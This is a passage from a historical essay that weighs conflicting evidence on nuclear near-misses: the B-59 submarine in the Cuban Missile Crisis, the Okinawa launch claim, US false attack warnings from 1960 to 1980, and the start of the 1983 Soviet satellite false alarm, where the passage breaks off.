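| Five independent crews of two, any two crews enough | 0.20 | 0.0004 |

Common-cause failure is a danger here too. Firing a nuclear torpedo from the Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962 reportedly required officers to agree, but that would have been little protection if they had all reasoned alike. Minuteman crews have the same training, pass the same screening and would all receive the same message. They can also share bad habits. In 2014, the Air Force removed nearly half of the 190 missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana from duty after an exam-cheating scandal, the Arms Control Association reported.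 Since the screening programme also removes people who seem unlikely to turn their keys, 0.3 is probably too high as well.

The last row of the table is closest to Minuteman. Blair's crew was primarily responsible for ten missiles and served as backup for forty more, which suggests that five crews shared fifty missiles. Each crew obeys the wrongful order with probability 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), and the launch fails only if fewer than two of the five crews obey. The probability that it fails is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for a single officer acting alone or for ten officers who all think alike. Requiring a second crew's vote makes it much harder for one rogue crew to start a launch, but when every crew has received the same order, any two that obey can launch despite the others' refusal.

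## The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962

In October 1962, some officers in charge of nuclear weapons suspected that war had already begun. The most famous of them served on the Soviet submarine B-59. Men who sailed with its captain said that on 27 October he ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo for use against the American ships above, then changed his mind. Many accounts credit another officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, with changing it.

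The crisis began with a Soviet plan, approved in May 1962, to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, presented it as a way to save the island from an American invasion. It would also offset the American lead in missiles, some of which stood in Turkey and Italy. American intelligence discovered the Cuban sites on 14 October. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop further weapons deliveries. It took effect two days later. The worst of the crisis ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home.

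### The hunt for B-59

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Bay, in the Soviet Arctic, on the night of 1 October. They had orders to reach the Cuban port of Mariel unseen and open a naval base there. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) reports that each carried one nuclear torpedo, with a range of nineteen kilometres and a 15-kiloton warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about these warheads.

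A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water. To recharge them, it must surface or raise a breathing tube from just below the surface to take in air for its engines, and aircraft can then find it. Warm seas made this worse for the Soviet crews, because their batteries cooled poorly and they had to charge them slowly. Drent reconstructs the hunt for B-59 from American logs. A patrol aircraft sighted the submarine on the surface on 25 October. Early on 27 October, aircraft from the carrier Randolph found it again with floating listening devices, and helicopters and three destroyers joined them. The Americans could force the submarine up without damaging it by following it until its batteries ran down.

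On 24 October, the US Navy issued a notice on how it would signal submarines to surface (National Security Archive, 2012). American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and a submarine that heard them should surface heading east. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry.

It is doubtful whether B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, ever saw this notice. The surviving Soviet commanders said in interviews that they had not received it. Drent writes that it did reach B-59 through Moscow's radio broadcast to submarines. His source for the broadcast is *October Fury*, a book by the American naval veteran Peter Huchthausen, which he criticises elsewhere for its imagined dialogue. Moscow broadcast at a fixed hour, four in the afternoon near Cuba. To listen, a submarine had to rise to periscope depth in daylight and put up an antenna while aircraft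 were searching for it. B-59 could therefore have missed the message even if Moscow sent it.

Even a captain who knew the procedure might not have recognised it. The practice depth charges contained about as much explosive as a hand grenade. John Peterson, who served on the destroyer Beale, recalled in 2002 that his shipmates found them feeble, so they pushed grenades into cardboard toilet-roll tubes, which delayed the explosion until the cardboard fell apart deep under water, close to the hull. Vadim Orlov, a 25-year-old lieutenant in charge of the submarine's radio-intercept team, compared the effect in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. He remembered temperatures of 45 to 50°C, nearly deadly levels of carbon dioxide, and men on duty fainting one after another.

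### Conflicting accounts of what Savitsky ordered

In Orlov's account, the danger came while the submarine was under water. After about four hours of explosions, one seemed much stronger than a grenade. Savitsky was exhausted and could not reach Moscow by radio. He lost his temper, summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and told him to assemble it for battle. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not report what Arkhipov said.

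Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, told a different story in 2012. He knew the men but was not aboard B-59. In his version, which the National Security Archive (2022) published, B-59 had already surfaced in the dark. Savitsky came up to the conning tower, the raised structure above the hull, where searchlights shone in his eyes and aircraft were firing. He concluded that war had started, and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But the signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

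Two more members of the crew left accounts: Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded one of the torpedo units, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator. Peace News, a British pacifist magazine, summarises them from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. Both men agreed with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was submerged and then relented. Leonenko also described a second scare, on the surface, which resembles Ketov's except for the most important point, that the crew had started to obey Savitsky's order. In Ketov's account, a blocked stairway stopped the order before anybody could act on it. In Leonenko's, Savitsky got below and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo and aim it at the destroyer Cony. The signals officer, climbing down behind him, got stuck with his searchlight. Arkhipov, who was still above, saw the Cony flashing a message and shouted down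 to stop the preparations, and the crew closed the torpedo tube.

Gary Slaughter, an American signaller on the Cony, supported part of this account. He remembered that an aircraft dropped blinding flares to light its photographs, and that his captain told him to signal an apology. Slaughter had no reason to protect Soviet reputations, but he could not have known what Savitsky ordered.

Arkhipov's only known public statement about that night is a talk he gave in Moscow in October 1997, the year before he died. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and firing more than 300 shells. He mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting the headline of a 1995 newspaper article based on interviews with Orlov. He called the article an attempt to defame Soviet naval leaders. He suggested that a captain could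 have dived by instinct after the first burst of fire, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it. "That is war," he added. But in his account, the searchlights blinded Savitsky and left him unable to give orders, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the shots were going wide.

The National Security Archive treats this talk as implicit confirmation of the incident. Read literally, the talk is closer to a denial, because it describes a man who was unable to give orders and so could not have ordered a torpedo. But Arkhipov plainly wanted to defend the navy, so his failure to mention such an order proves little. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962, probably written mainly by Arkhipov, presents the same problem. It mentions no incident on B-59. The Archive infers that the commanders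 were hiding one, but an uneventful night would explain the omission just as well.

| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky called for the torpedo | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard, below | Under water | His own second thoughts, after consulting Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Ketov | On another submarine | On the surface | A blocked stairway, then Arkhipov |
| Leonenko | Aboard, below | Under water, and again on the surface | Second thoughts the first time, Arkhipov the second |
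| Mikhailov | Aboard, below | Under water | Second thoughts |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | Not mentioned | The searchlights blinded him, then he saw that the shots were going wide |

It is uncertain whether there was any gunfire. Drent dismisses a report that Tracker aircraft strafed the submarine's wake, because Trackers carried no machine guns and their crews' reports describe no firing. But Leonenko blamed a Neptune, a different type of aircraft. Some of what the Soviet officers took for shooting may have been Slaughter's flares.

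Three men who were aboard agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied under water, which makes it more likely than not that he did. But they all spoke decades later, and Leonenko's and Mikhailov's accounts came out after Orlov's had become famous. Savitsky died before the story became public. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have given such an order. Ketov was one of those commanders, so he had either changed his mind by 2012 or had been keeping quiet. *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* (Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis; Komarov, 2022), a Russian history of the submarines' part in the crisis, warns that the crews' published memoirs are one-sided and that the memoirists did not check them against documents. The documents that might settle the matter are still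 secret.

### Who could fire the torpedo

In the popular story, Arkhipov cast the deciding vote. According to National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, a captain could fire only if all three senior officers aboard consented. Savitsky had one supporter, and Arkhipov refused. The magazine cautions that the details are controversial. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) gives a variant in which the consent of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov's mattered only because he happened to be on board.

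Orlov, the usual source for the scene, describes a consultation but not a vote, and he does not report that Maslennikov wanted to fire. The historian who interviewed Ketov for the National Security Archive has said that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire, so such a rule may have existed. But the rules the submariners themselves described concerned orders from Moscow and the circumstances of an attack.

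Sources disagree about when a Soviet submarine captain could fire his nuclear torpedo. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed seventeen veteran submarine officers, wrote that only a special order from the defence minister could release it. Arkhipov quoted a written instruction that let a captain under armed attack use conventional weapons, but not nuclear ones, without an order. According to the National Security Archive, the captains also had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked them and holed the hull. *October Fury* gives a looser version of these instructions, in which an attack alone was enough. Drent finds this version less credible because one of the captains later in the book opens his sealed orders and finds the rule that Mozgovoi gives.

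Savitsky therefore had no right to fire under the written rule. The Archive's version of the spoken rule didn't allow it either, because nothing had breached his submarine's hull. The version in *October Fury* would have allowed it, but only because he mistook signals for an attack.

It is harder to establish whether he could physically have fired. None of these accounts mentions a coded lock like the ones Kennedy had ordered that June for American weapons in NATO. A special officer accompanied each nuclear torpedo, and the need for his cooperation was probably the main obstacle. An account of events on B-130, another of the four submarines, shows how this might have worked, though it needs some caution because Burr and Blanton take it from *October Fury*. With American charges exploding nearby, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one.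 The officer in charge of the weapon told him that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. Shumkov told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it, "because we would go up with it if we did". He had given the order to impress the political officer. It is not clear whether the weapons officer meant that arming the torpedo was impossible or merely forbidden.

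Shumkov's order to prepare the torpedo was therefore not a decision to fire it. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that failing equipment and unreliable communications might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear torpedoes more than once. But a launch from B-59 would still have required Savitsky to stay angry, the weapons officer to comply, and the crew to load and fire a torpedo that was likely to kill them too.

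Arkhipov probably helped to calm Savitsky, who had misread the situation. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, held the same rank as Savitsky and, in Drent's words, was "sharing command", so Savitsky had good reason to listen to him. But nobody can show that Savitsky would otherwise have fired, and Orlov's account suggests he was already recovering his temper. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, told reporters in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", which is too strong a claim on this evidence. If the second scare happened as Leonenko described it, however, Arkhipov was the only senior officer in a position to see the signal, and his part was much larger.

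Burr and Blanton thought an accident more likely than a deliberate launch, as did Orlov and Captain Joseph Bouchard, who wrote a study of American naval operations in the crisis. Men fainting in the heat could have mishandled a torpedo, and an officer's good judgement offers little protection against that. An accident could have been as bad as a deliberate launch. American carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard, and Burr and Blanton thought the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo in kind.

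### Two U-2s on one day

Hours before B-59 surfaced, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Two Soviet generals on the island had given the order on their own initiative. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrongly assumed that Moscow had decided to escalate, which was a reasonable guess for anyone who believed that Soviet officers acted only on orders.

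Kennedy and his advisers had agreed earlier in the week that if a missile site shot down a U-2, American aircraft would destroy the site. When a U-2 was shot down, Kennedy held back the strike. He could do so because the aircraft still needed his order. In 1914, the German and Russian staffs had claimed that railway timetables left their leaders no such choice. The delay gave Khrushchev time to answer, which he did the next day.

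The Joint Chiefs recommended a much larger response, with air strikes across Cuba followed by an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. If American troops had landed, Soviet commanders there would have had to decide, as Savitsky did, whether to use nuclear weapons, but on a far larger scale and under a real attack.

The other U-2 was flying near the North Pole, where its compass was unreliable. The northern lights dazzled the pilot, and he strayed over Siberia. A Soviet radar operator could have taken the plane for a last reconnaissance flight before an American attack. The US Air Force sent fighters from Alaska to protect him. The Joint Chiefs ordered them up without knowing that ground crews had armed them with nuclear air-to-air missiles, as was routine once the alert level rose.

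The pilot got home without a clash because the American and Soviet fighters did not meet. Nobody doubted a report or refused an order, so there was no brake in this episode. Routinely arming the American fighters with nuclear missiles moved a decision about nuclear weapons from Washington to the cockpit, the opposite of what designed friction is supposed to do. Because Eisenhower had authorised the use of nuclear weapons for air defence in advance, a fighter pilot who fired one of these missiles might even have believed he was within the rules.

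### The Okinawa claim

In 2015 Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, reported an account by John Bordne, a former US Air Force missile mechanic, of a launch order that his crew did not carry out. According to Bordne, he was on duty on 28 October 1962 in a bunker on Okinawa, then under US control, with a crew responsible for four nuclear Mace missiles. They received a coded order to launch, which proved authentic. Captain William Bassett, the crew's launch officer, held back because only one of the four missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union and he could not see why other countries should be involved. A lieutenant in charge of another crew was going ahead, so Bassett sent two armed men to stop him. Bordne then suggested that the major who had sent the order might have made a mistake. Bassett asked the major to confirm or cancel the order, and the major cancelled it within seconds.

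If this happened, it was a clear case of a junior officer stopping a mistaken but authenticated order. But Bordne is the only person who tells the story, and Bassett is dead. Six airmen who served at the Okinawa missile sites during the crisis told Stars and Stripes they did not believe it, and Air Force historians could find no record of it. Gene Stirewalt, whose team checked the launch crews' work, remembered a briefing on Cuba and three alerts on his shift, but said his team would have been "neck-deep" in any investigation of a near-launch.

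The story had spread partly because the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that a second crew member had confirmed it. Stars and Stripes found this man, who said he had been in the power room at the time and had never heard of a launch order until Bordne told him about it half a century later.

George Mindling, who maintained Mace missiles in Germany and co-wrote a history of the programme, raises technical objections to Bordne's account in *Near Nuclear Launch* (2025). Bordne said that the captain's pouch held launch keys and the target for each missile. Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa from 1965, told Mindling that there were no pouches or launch keys, and that crews did not know their targets. This contradicts the reason Bordne gave for Bassett's refusal, although procedures may have changed by 1965. Bordne also said that his unit was at DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of alert,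 but Mindling found no evidence of that level in the Pacific. This weakens Bordne's reliability more than his story, because Mindling acknowledges that the missiles were ready to launch at any alert level. Mindling adds that the version Bordne told him in about 2007 did not include the armed guards.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote a book on nuclear accidents, pointed out to Stars and Stripes that a gap in the squadron's records would not disprove the claim, because units sometimes cover up embarrassing events. But the supporting evidence is still missing. In the B-59 case, several crew members, an American signaller and the ships' logs at least confirm that the encounter took place. Mindling suspects that something unusual happened on Bordne's shift and that his memory exaggerated it over fifty years. Another airman, Larry Havemann, thought a message might have been misread.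 Until better evidence appears, the Okinawa refusal should not count as a case in which hesitation stopped escalation.

### How Kennedy and Khrushchev stepped back

The evidence of the two leaders' hesitation is much clearer, because people around them wrote it down or recorded it at the time. According to McNamara's notes, General Walter Sweeney of the US Air Force told Kennedy on 21 October that even a successful air strike would probably miss some of the missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, opposed the strike, partly because nobody could predict the Soviet reply and a strike might lead to general nuclear war. Many of the president's advisers wanted to bomb, but he chose the blockade, which put pressure on Khrushchev and still left him several days to reconsider.

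Notes from meetings of the Soviet leadership show that Khrushchev began to retreat almost as soon as Kennedy announced the blockade. He ordered ships still on their way to Cuba to turn back, and told his commanders on the island not to use nuclear weapons without a direct order from Moscow. On 27 October, White House tapes recorded Kennedy saying that the United States could hardly launch a bloody invasion of Cuba when it could have got the Soviet missiles removed by trading American missiles in Turkey. That day Robert Kennedy offered the Soviet ambassador that trade, on condition that it stayed secret. In case the private offer failed, the president also arranged for a former United Nations official to ask the Secretary-General to propose the exchange publicly, so that Kennedy could accept it without appearing to have proposed it himself.

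Khrushchev accepted the next morning, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and the secret promise to withdraw the missiles from Turkey. The officers on B-59 and Okinawa had no part in this agreement. Neither leader knew what had happened on the submarine, and American officials did not learn that it had carried a nuclear torpedo until decades later.

The leaders did not have matters under control. Kennedy had worried about the submarines from the start, and Robert Kennedy wrote that the president was most worried during the minutes on 24 October when McNamara explained the signalling charges to him. Yet he let the navy go ahead, and sailors on the Beale still made their grenades more frightening. Drent notes that the Soviet leadership decided on 22 October that the four submarines should continue their voyage. They later received orders to wait in patrol areas, but Khrushchev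 did not call them home when he turned the ships back. His restraint was effective in Cuba, where his instructions could reach the commanders, but much less so at sea, where B-59 could not contact Moscow at all.

Even in Cuba, restraint sometimes failed, as when two Soviet generals had a U-2 shot down. That incident may have helped bring about the settlement. Khrushchev also had a message from Fidel Castro calling for a nuclear first strike, and he could reasonably fear that he was losing control of events on the island. Kennedy had similar fears about his own side. The danger pushed both leaders towards a deal, as Trachtenberg thinks it did in July 1914, but this time they had a private channel and forces that did not have to act at once.

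Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the crisis by their own caution, but they could do so only because the officers at sea had not fired first. B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October, when Kennedy's offer was on its way to Moscow and Khrushchev had not yet accepted it. If a nuclear weapon had exploded among the American ships that night, Kennedy would have been told of a Soviet attack, and he would have been under great pressure to drop the offer.

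The danger at sea continued after Khrushchev accepted the agreement on 28 October. That day, the Soviet submarine B-88 left Kamchatka in the Soviet Far East with orders to attack Pearl Harbor if war broke out. Burr and Blanton report that it reached Hawaii on 10 November and patrolled there for four days. Moscow then ordered it home but cancelled the recall the same day.

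## False attack warnings in the United States, 1960 to 1980

When a screen in an American warning centre showed a Soviet attack, officers could usually check it against another source of information, whereas Savitsky, cut off from Moscow aboard B-59, could not find out whether war had started. Between 1960 and 1980, these checks repeatedly exposed false alarms within minutes, but bomber crews and command aircraft sometimes began to move before the checks were finished.

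On 5 October 1960 an early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported dozens of Soviet missiles heading for North America. NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, cited in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officials later worked out that the radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the signals "echoes from the moon" and says people quickly recognized that the report was false. Neither account says how many minutes that took, but radars of this type gave only about fifteen minutes' warning of a real attack. NORAD also had no infrared satellites to check the radar against, because the United States was not ready to deploy them until the end of the decade.

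### How an alarm climbed

By 1979 the system had infrared satellites as well as radars, and something that caused a false reading in one kind of sensor was unlikely to cause one in the other. Four command posts monitored the system: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed the results to the other three.

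US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described three levels of conference call in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers held a missile display conference about anything unusual. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and forces took steps to survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

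| Type of conference, January 1979 to June 1980 | Number |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms?* reported 147 false alarms, four of which led forces to take preliminary action. Four is too low, because bomber crews also started their engines on 6 June 1980, although nobody had convened a threat assessment conference. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a few Soviet test launches might stay on the displays long enough for Strategic Air Command to alert crews or start engines.

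The first of the four threat assessment conferences shows how much depended on a duty officer's judgement. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) explained in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have called a higher conference with Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

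Odom found it "chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He wrote that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision. Of the alarms in this period, this one came closest to depending on one man's hesitation to make a telephone call.

### 9 November 1979: a simulated war on live screens

Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Odom passed on Brown's report to Carter that more than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines. The other command posts received the same picture. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

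Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and that no American nuclear force went to a higher state of alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, reports that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had better information and wrote within two weeks of the incident, but he had reason to play it down. The New York Times reported a low-level alert at missile bases, so his account is less reliable on the missiles than on the bombers.

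Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected nothing coming from the sea. A threat assessment conference convened by the Pentagon's duty officer judged the attack warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram to the American mission at NATO, gave the same figure and said that all the commands had agreed.

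The National Security Archive's headline on its declassified documents says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives the figure of eight minutes, but says NORAD was by then confident that *no* attack was under way. This version fits Brown's report and the State Department's telegram much better. NORAD officers also told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. The headline may have left out the word "no" by mistake.

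NORAD had been testing software with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning system. Newspapers incorrectly blamed a man for loading the wrong training tape. General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, reported in March that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault, and he could not tell whether a person, the computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors refused because there was no money.

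### March 1980: test data again, then real missiles

Brown assured Carter in November that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. On 5 March 1980, a radar computer on the West Coast treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, set a switch the wrong way and sent out test data as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that NORAD held only the lowest level of conference each time and that no forces reacted. Brown's rules had not stopped test data from getting through, but they had prepared people to recognise it. For the second test, the organisers had warned everybody 72 hours ahead and kept a voice line open.

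Real missiles caused the alarm of 14 March. Soviet forces on a training exercise launched four submarine missiles from near the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. NORAD's computers drew a "fan" showing where each missile might land, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom noted that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9.30 p.m., two minutes before the threat assessment conference began. The president's airborne command post started rolling as the conference began. The conference ended five minutes later, after officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

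A second type of sensor could not have shown that this alarm was false, because satellite and radar would both have confirmed a launch. Officers had to wait for the flight path to become clear. Odom thought they might have avoided the conference, but he considered it prudent to convene it.

### June 1980: the failed chip

The June 1980 alarms began in a device that packaged NORAD's warning messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format it would use for an attack, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A faulty chip, reported to cost 46 cents, began replacing some zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

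On 28 May the fault put 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's screen and 9,000 on the reserve centre's for only about six seconds, and nobody acted. The fault returned at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June. This timeline combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter four days later.

| Minutes after the first display | What happened |
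|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200 |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2–6 | The screen clears; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 submarine missiles |
| 12–32 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference; NORAD reports no attack |
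| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Strategic Air Command had telephoned NORAD soon after the first display, and NORAD had no sign of a launch. The numbers changed erratically, as they would not in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed. Brown later told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

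Stopping the reaction took another half hour, partly because of how the Pentagon tried to end it. Hart and Goldwater found that by then staff at all the command posts believed the data were false. The duty officer convened the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew. But under standing procedure, the conference also signaled the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The plane left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. At Andrews Air Force Base, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown, the Pentagon's watch officer ordered it to hold there once the missiles had disappeared from his screen.

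On the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the false warning recurred. Bomber crews started their engines again. This time duty officers called a missile display conference within two minutes and NORAD immediately declared no confidence in the data, but the bomber alert still lasted seventeen minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) recorded that the president's command aircraft did not move.

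### The night call to Brzezinski

In 1996 Robert Gates, who had served on the national security staff, published a much-repeated story about these alarms that Brzezinski had told him. In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski had decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. He let his wife sleep, thinking that everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

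In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The Arms Control Association dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits both the hour of the call and the 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's screen. Odom's notes also support the June date. He wrote of the June conference that he had "monitored the call last night" and found it "eerie". The exercise tape Gates mentions belongs to the November alarm, so either he or Brzezinski probably mixed up details of the two. Brzezinski's decision to wait is believable and would count as a brake, but the evidence for it is a second-hand memory with at least one misplaced detail.

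### Brown's assurance

On 7 June Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. Six days later he suggested that officials say in public that human safeguards would catch every false alert and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

No human safeguard preceded the order for bomber crews to start their engines on 3 June. The order went out in under two minutes, at about the time officers were recognising the error or slightly before. Brown explained that the lack of a safeguard was deliberate. The United States had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but the bombers now waited on the ground and risked being destroyed there unless they got ready on any warning, however unlikely. After the June alarms, Strategic Air Command began requiring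 its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before taking this step.

Hart and Goldwater accepted Brown's reasoning. They called the engine starts prudent, said that senior leaders controlled the many steps between starting engines and attacking, and denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. The evidence supports them for June 1980, but it does not establish the much larger claim of "no chance", and Brown had already been wrong in November about keeping test data out of the system. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. The Soviet launches near the Kuriles had taken place less than three months before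 the chip failed.

The safeguards could also hinder the response to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after officers decided that the data were false, and asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that followed a false one. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a true one.

Americans also could not control how Soviet officers might read their precautions. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The administration replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought that Washington would have worried just as much about a Soviet alarm that sent a dozen planes into the air. He wrote in a State Department memo (1979) that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency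 about them disturbed him. When journalists asked in June 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The following month, in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, Odom (1980) argued against a White House inquiry, partly because it could open debates that "we cannot win" about weaknesses in the command system.

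### Why the alarms went no further

No officer in these episodes refused an order to launch, because no alarm came close to producing one. The decisive evidence in November 1979 and June 1980 was that raw satellite and radar data showed no launches. Wright thinks that low tension in November also made officers sceptical from the start, but the political mood probably had less influence than the sensors. By June 1980, Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse, yet officers recognised the false attacks caused by the chip at least as quickly. However, June 1980 was not an acute crisis, which would have been a harder test.

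Having officers at several posts question the warnings at once also helped, but only because the posts had different information. In November the false data appeared on NORAD's screens, and officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon saw within a minute that the direct feeds did not match. In June the false data appeared on screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon, but not on NORAD's. A fault in the satellites would have affected all four posts at once, and their officers would have had to wait several minutes for radar data.

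## Soviet and Russian false alarms, 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite fault caused a computer south of Moscow to report, from satellite data alone, that the United States had launched a nuclear missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the shift, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Whether he prevented a war depends on what the officers and politicians above him would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

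### Sunlight over Montana

The satellites belonged to a new system called Oko, an archaic Russian word for "eye". Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders fifteen minutes' warning at most. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimate that the satellites could extend this to perhaps thirty minutes, because they detected a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. The armed forces accepted Oko for service in December 1982, although it was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

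The satellite on watch that night, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe and viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on. Soviet designers had chosen this angle so that sunlight reflected from the ground would pass through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared light, before reaching the sensor. Around the autumn equinox, however, the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun lined up. Forden and colleagues suggest that high clouds, with little air above them, then reflected a glare as bright as a missile's exhaust, and that the computer counted five launches as the light caught one cloud after another. They acknowledge that the clouds are a guess, but a Soviet commission of inquiry reportedly reached a similar conclusion, that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

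### What Petrov did

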